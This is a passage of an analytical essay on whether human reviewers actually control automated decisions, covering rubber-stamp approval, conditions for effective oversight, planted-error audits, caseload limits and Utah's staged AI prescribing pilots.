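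Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the person's role, because each role requires different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions needs to understand how the system reached them, but doesn't need the power to overrule it.

### Control without approving each decision

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for human control that don't require anyone to approve each decision. The paper starts from "guidance control", an idea in the philosophy of free will. Roughly, a person controls an action if it comes from her own way of deciding and she would have acted differently given a good enough reason.

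"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" sets two conditions for such control. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. Under the "tracing" condition, people must be able to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or operation. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and to recognise that others may hold her responsible for what it does.

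Suppose the benefits software pays and refuses claims without anyone's approval. It meets the tracking condition if evidence that matters under the law, such as a doctor's letter, changes the result as it should. It meets the tracing condition if, for example, the head of the unit knows how the software handles such evidence and where it fails, and accepts responsibility for its decisions. The officer who approves 400 recommendations without reading them doesn't help to meet either condition. She would approve a recommendation whatever the letter said, and she doesn't know why the software made it.

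One difficulty is deciding whose reasons should count. A department may want to save money while the law requires it to pay everyone who is entitled. Software that responded perfectly to the department's wishes would be under the department's control, but that control wouldn't protect claimants. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven present their conditions as necessary, so meeting both doesn't prove that people have meaningful control. Neither condition gives a claimant a hearing, so the conditions address accountability better than dignity.

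### When the person merely approves

Dignity and accountability seem to be lost first as a reviewer pays less attention. Suppose the officer reads one claim in ten and approves the rest unread. She may still catch about a tenth of the software's errors, or more if she picks the doubtful claims. But nobody has considered the circumstances of the other nine claimants, and she must answer for decisions she didn't really make. She deserves some blame if she had time to read the claims, but if she didn't, most of the blame belongs to whoever set her caseload.

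The friction argument is stronger, because even a person who only clicks "approve" limits how many decisions an organisation can make. Huq accepts that keeping a person involved might be justified if it slowed the growth of lethal drone use without seriously harming a war effort. The department running Robodebt carried out far more reviews once it had removed most of the human checking. But requiring a person's approval limits decisions only weakly if reviewers can sign refusals in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did. A legal cap on the number of decisions would be more reliable.

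A person who merely approves a system's decisions can also make the system look safer than it is. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is named after the practice of advertising a "human in the loop" without evidence that the person has any effect. Most of the roles in the table that such a person can still play serve the organisation or its staff rather than the people the organisation judges.

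### What public leaders have asked for

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, October 2026). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. He called for institutions, especially international ones, to put ethical principles into practice.

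This leaves open what an overseer must do. "Oversight" could mean approving each decision, being able to stop the system, or auditing it afterwards. An officer who spends 20 seconds reviewing a bombing target is overseeing the decision in some sense. It is also unclear whether refusing someone a visa or a welfare payment counts as a decision about freedom or life.

The UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out his plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

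Burnham is mainly concerned with control of the technology as a whole, which is compatible with letting software decide individual cases. Britain's data protection law now allows organisations to make many significant decisions that way. His proposal leaves open which people should have control and how they would prove they have it. The independent checks could help them prove it if inspectors tested whether overseers catch errors, instead of just confirming that someone has the job.

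## What makes human authority effective in practice?

A person who must approve a decision needs more than formal authority to control it in practice. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that someone overseeing a system is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, which means she can change the outcome, and epistemic access, which means she knows enough about the system and the case to recognise a problem. She also needs self-control, which she may lose if she is exhausted, and "fitting intentions", so that she is willing to make the effort.

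The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, adapts this list in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It replaces self-control with agency, which a reviewer lacks if she fears how her employer will react when she overrides the system. The EDPS adds that some local managers in Poland's job centres discouraged or prohibited changes to the computer's result. It also wants employers to provide enough time, training and expertise.

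An inspector could check most of these conditions for the benefits officer with 400 claims a day.

| Condition | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Whether her rejections actually change payments |
| Information | Whether she can open the original documents, and does |
| Time | How long a colleague needs to decide similar claims properly |
| Competence | How often she is right on test claims without the system's help |
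| Freedom from penalty | Whether officers who disagree more get worse appraisals |
| Willingness | Whether her targets reward correct decisions or only fast ones |

Willingness may be the hardest condition to secure. The EDPS describes experiments on hiring and lending decisions that the EU's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. The professionals were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An office could therefore meet every other condition and still make decisions that suit the office rather than the claimant.

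Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch many errors. Green points out that checking an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one. Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to test "reviewing power" directly, for example by measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch.

### Six remedies for individual review

An officer who records her own answer before seeing the software's output can't have taken it from the software. Green cites laboratory studies in which answering first improved the decisions people made with an algorithm's help, and the EDPS recommends it for tasks that aren't urgent. But some of the dermatology doctors who consulted CORA switched from right answers to wrong ones, even though they had all answered first.

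An official who decides each claim before seeing the software's recommendation has to do the whole job, so the software will save her almost no time. Doing this for five randomly chosen claims a day, at 24 minutes each, would take two hours and would at least show how often the recommendation changes her mind. There appears to be no field test of whether deciding first improves decisions in a working public office.

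Requiring people to give reasons both when they agree with an automated system and when they disagree makes approval no easier than rejection, and leaves a written record for auditors. The evidence for this practice is indirect, mainly Beck and colleagues' finding on laborious corrections, and there appears to be no field test. Green lists the one-sided version, in which only overrides need a justification and a supervisor's approval, among the practices that still need evaluation.

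Writing 400 reasons would take most of the officer's day. She would soon start pasting in stock phrases such as "evidence consistent with recommendation", and software could write something more convincing for her. A short reason that must cite a particular document would be harder to fake, but it would take longer to write.

Planting known errors among the cases people review can help keep them attentive. Airport security already uses a version of this method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether she caught or missed them. Real weapons are rare, so the fictional ones give her a reason to keep looking, and her employer learns her detection rate. Routine use at airports shows that the method is practical, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives no figures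 for how much it improves detection. There appears to be no field test of the method with officials who review automated decisions.

A fake benefits claim is harder to make than a fake knife, because the bank statements, tenancy agreement and doctor's letter must all be consistent with each other. Twenty fakes a day would take 24 minutes of the officer's time even at her present speed. If the fakes all look alike, she will learn to recognise them.

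To audit approvals, a colleague decides a sample of the approved claims again without seeing the score or the officer's answer. Unlike planted errors, this can uncover kinds of mistake nobody had anticipated. Re-deciding 2% of the officer's claims, at 24 minutes each, would take more than three hours a day. The EDPS warns that sampling finds harm only after it has happened and does nothing for people outside the sample, and suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

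An audit also has to measure whether reviewers are right to follow a system's recommendations. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, but that figure doesn't show whether they should have. No field test appears to have examined whether such audits make reviewers more careful.

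**Limiting caseloads.** A smaller caseload is the obvious remedy for an officer with 72 seconds per claim, but also the most expensive. Reviewing all 400 claims at six minutes each would take five officers, and at 24 minutes each it would take 20. The right limit depends on the task. In the EDPS's example, checking that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence.

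No field test appears to have given some reviewers of automated decisions fewer cases than others and compared the errors they caught. More time per case may achieve little if reviewers don't know how to use it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers. Participants often checked every test one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's weak points or concentrate on borderline cases. But the groups had under 15 seconds per answer, so it's hard to tell whether the problem was the method or the lack of time.

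Software can send a person only the cases it marks as uncertain, which leaves more time for each. Suppose an officer has eight hours to review 400 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong. If she skims all 400 and catches four errors, 16 remain. If the software instead sends her only 40 uncertain cases, including 12 of the wrong ones, she has 12 minutes for each. If she corrects ten errors and makes none of her own, ten remain. Nobody will review eight of those, because the software was confident about them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns against assuming that a system will recognise an unusual case and hand it over.

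A Swedish breast screening trial came close to testing this remedy in the field. In the MASAI trial, which included about 106,000 women, software sorted half the mammograms by risk and sent most of them to one radiologist instead of the usual two. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, and they found 29% more cancers than in the comparison group. They also saw the software's risk scores, so the sorting may explain only part of the improvement. Every mammogram still had a human reader, which is much safer than leaving the cases the software was confident about unread. A benefits office could gain some of that safety by having the officer review a few randomly chosen claims along with the uncertain ones.

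### Approving the system before it decides anything

All six remedies are meant to improve the review of individual cases. Green thinks this can achieve only so much, because even a perfect reviewer would only ensure that an algorithm carries out its purpose accurately, and some purposes are unjust. Better review could make a system with an unjust purpose harder to oppose, because the agency could point to the reviewer as a safeguard.

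He proposes "institutional oversight" instead, in which an agency has to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency must first show that using it wouldn't cross a "red line", such as violating fundamental rights. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software should handle most of the decision, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. In the other two combinations, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

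The agency must also test any proposed human review, ideally with laypeople first and then with the staff who will do the job. Finally, it publishes its report and waits for approval by the public or an elected body. Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. No one appears to have tested his full procedure in the field.

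The EDPS summarises a related proposal by Laux to design institutions on the assumption that overseers may be biased, mistaken or self-interested. Organisations would have to justify each system in a detailed report. Overseers would serve limited terms or rotate, make decisions in groups and have narrow mandates. People affected could go to court, and the organisation would publish the results of tests of its oversight. Laux accepts that this wouldn't make AI systems free of risk. The EDPS adds that it may fail if the organisation's own norms are biased, since committee members can share a prejudice even if they rotate.

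Both proposals would cost money and slow adoption. If a system would prevent 50 wrongful refusals a month, delaying it for a year of reports, experiments and hearings would mean 600 more wrongful refusals. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) makes a related argument about EU law: trusting people by default can entrench bad practices and miss improvements from well-designed automation. Green could reply that nobody knows whether the system will prevent those refusals until somebody tests it. Robodebt supports his case, because a duty to publish a justification might have revealed the department's early legal warning about averaging.

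Green's reply is weaker for small, reversible uses, where an agency could learn more from a cautious trial than from another report. Public approval also depends on the judgment of the people giving it. Green calls broad participation in these decisions an open challenge, and a council could easily approve a bad system because it saves money. The approval may become outdated when the vendor updates the software.

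Institutional oversight is better suited to faults in the rule or the model. It can't entirely replace individual review, because it doesn't help a claimant whose doctor's letter the software has misread.

### Handing over in stages

An organisation can also reduce human review gradually as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with acne treatment. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which its AI prescribes creams and gels to adults with mild or moderate acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) says the state set aside its law requiring a licensed prescriber. Each prescription the AI writes still carries a clinician's name.

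Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks only a sample.

Reports differ on how often the last check takes place. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample, while HealthDay describes a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions.

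The physician starts by reviewing the AI's decisions before they take effect and ends up auditing them afterward. These reports tie each step of that change to the number of patients the AI has handled, which doesn't measure how well it has performed. If none of the first 100 patients suffers a serious prescribing error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). After 500 patients without one, the limit is about 0.6%. A limit of 0.6% may be good enough for a cream that causes dryness, but not for a drug that can cause liver failure.

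The company must report serious problems and other adverse events to the state within 24 hours, along with how often the AI and the physicians agree, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that they agreed in more than 96% of cases in the company's own tests. But a physician who sees the AI's prescription first may agree too readily. Better evidence for leaving the first stage would be agreement with physicians who chose a treatment without seeing the AI's choice, plus proof that the reviewers catch planted errors. Before moving to sample reviews, the state could also require an error rate below a preset limit and follow-up showing that patients' skin improved.

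The pilot should go back a stage after events such as a serious reaction that a physician would have prevented, too many errors in a sample, a new version of the AI, or a new type of drug. The sample may miss a problem, however. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong, a random 10% sample has about a one-in-three chance of containing none of them. Going back also requires enough physicians to approve every prescription again, which is easy with 100 patients and much harder with 10,000.

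It also matters who decides on each step in reducing human review. Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, which renews existing prescriptions, also reduces review in stages. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had heard about the agreement only after it was made, and recommended suspending the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. HealthDay reports that the state kept the programme but removed two drugs from its list.

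Nolla met the board before its pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. This fits Laux's approach, because the company doesn't choose its own overseer. Two newer Utah pilots need regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight. This is a better condition than a patient count if the regulators look at the results before they sign.

### An audit with 200 planted errors

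Suppose the benefits office wants to measure how much control its officer has. It finds 400 old claims on which two experienced colleagues, working separately, reached the same answer. It disguises the claimants' identities and attaches a wrong recommendation to 200 claims and a correct one to the other 200. It then mixes eight of these claims a day into the officer's normal work for 50 days. She knows she is being tested but not which claims are tests. Someone removes the test claims before any letter or payment goes out.

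The 200 correct recommendations are necessary because an officer can catch errors by rejecting claims at random.

| Planted errors caught | Correct recommendations rejected | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | She can't tell right from wrong, or isn't trying to |
| 40 of 200 | 4 of 200 | She recognises some errors, but most get through |
| 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 | She rejects nearly everything, regardless of the evidence |
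| 160 of 200 | 4 of 200 | She usually recognises an error and acts on it |

The officer who catches 40 errors and wrongly rejects four correct recommendations probably has a true detection rate between 15% and 26%, allowing for chance. If the planted errors resemble the real ones, the software determines the outcome in roughly four out of five cases where it is wrong. She has formal authority over all of these cases but little practical control.

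She may lack time, evidence or training, or her manager may punish disagreement, so the result doesn't show that she is careless. To check whether time is the problem, the office could repeat the test with 40 claims a day, which gives her 12 minutes for each. If she then catches 150, the caseload was probably the main problem. If she still catches 40, hiring more officers won't help much until the office finds the cause.

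An officer who catches 160 of the 200 planted errors and wrongly rejects four has much more control, and her true detection rate is probably between 74% and 85%. But the 40 errors she missed may not be random. If half the planted errors were overpayments and half were wrongful refusals, she might have caught every overpayment and only 60 of the 100 refusals. Her review would then protect the office's budget well but protect claimants much less.

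Her score also doesn't cover the 1,600 claims that the software paid without her. It doesn't show that her rejections have any effect either, because the test claims never reached the payment system. The office would have to follow some real rejections to see whether the payments changed.

The test also relies on the colleagues' answers being correct. If the whole department misunderstands the law, the colleagues will mark unlawful decisions as right. Robodebt's managers could have run this test with income averaging as the correct method, and an officer could have caught 160 planted errors while still approving invalid debts.
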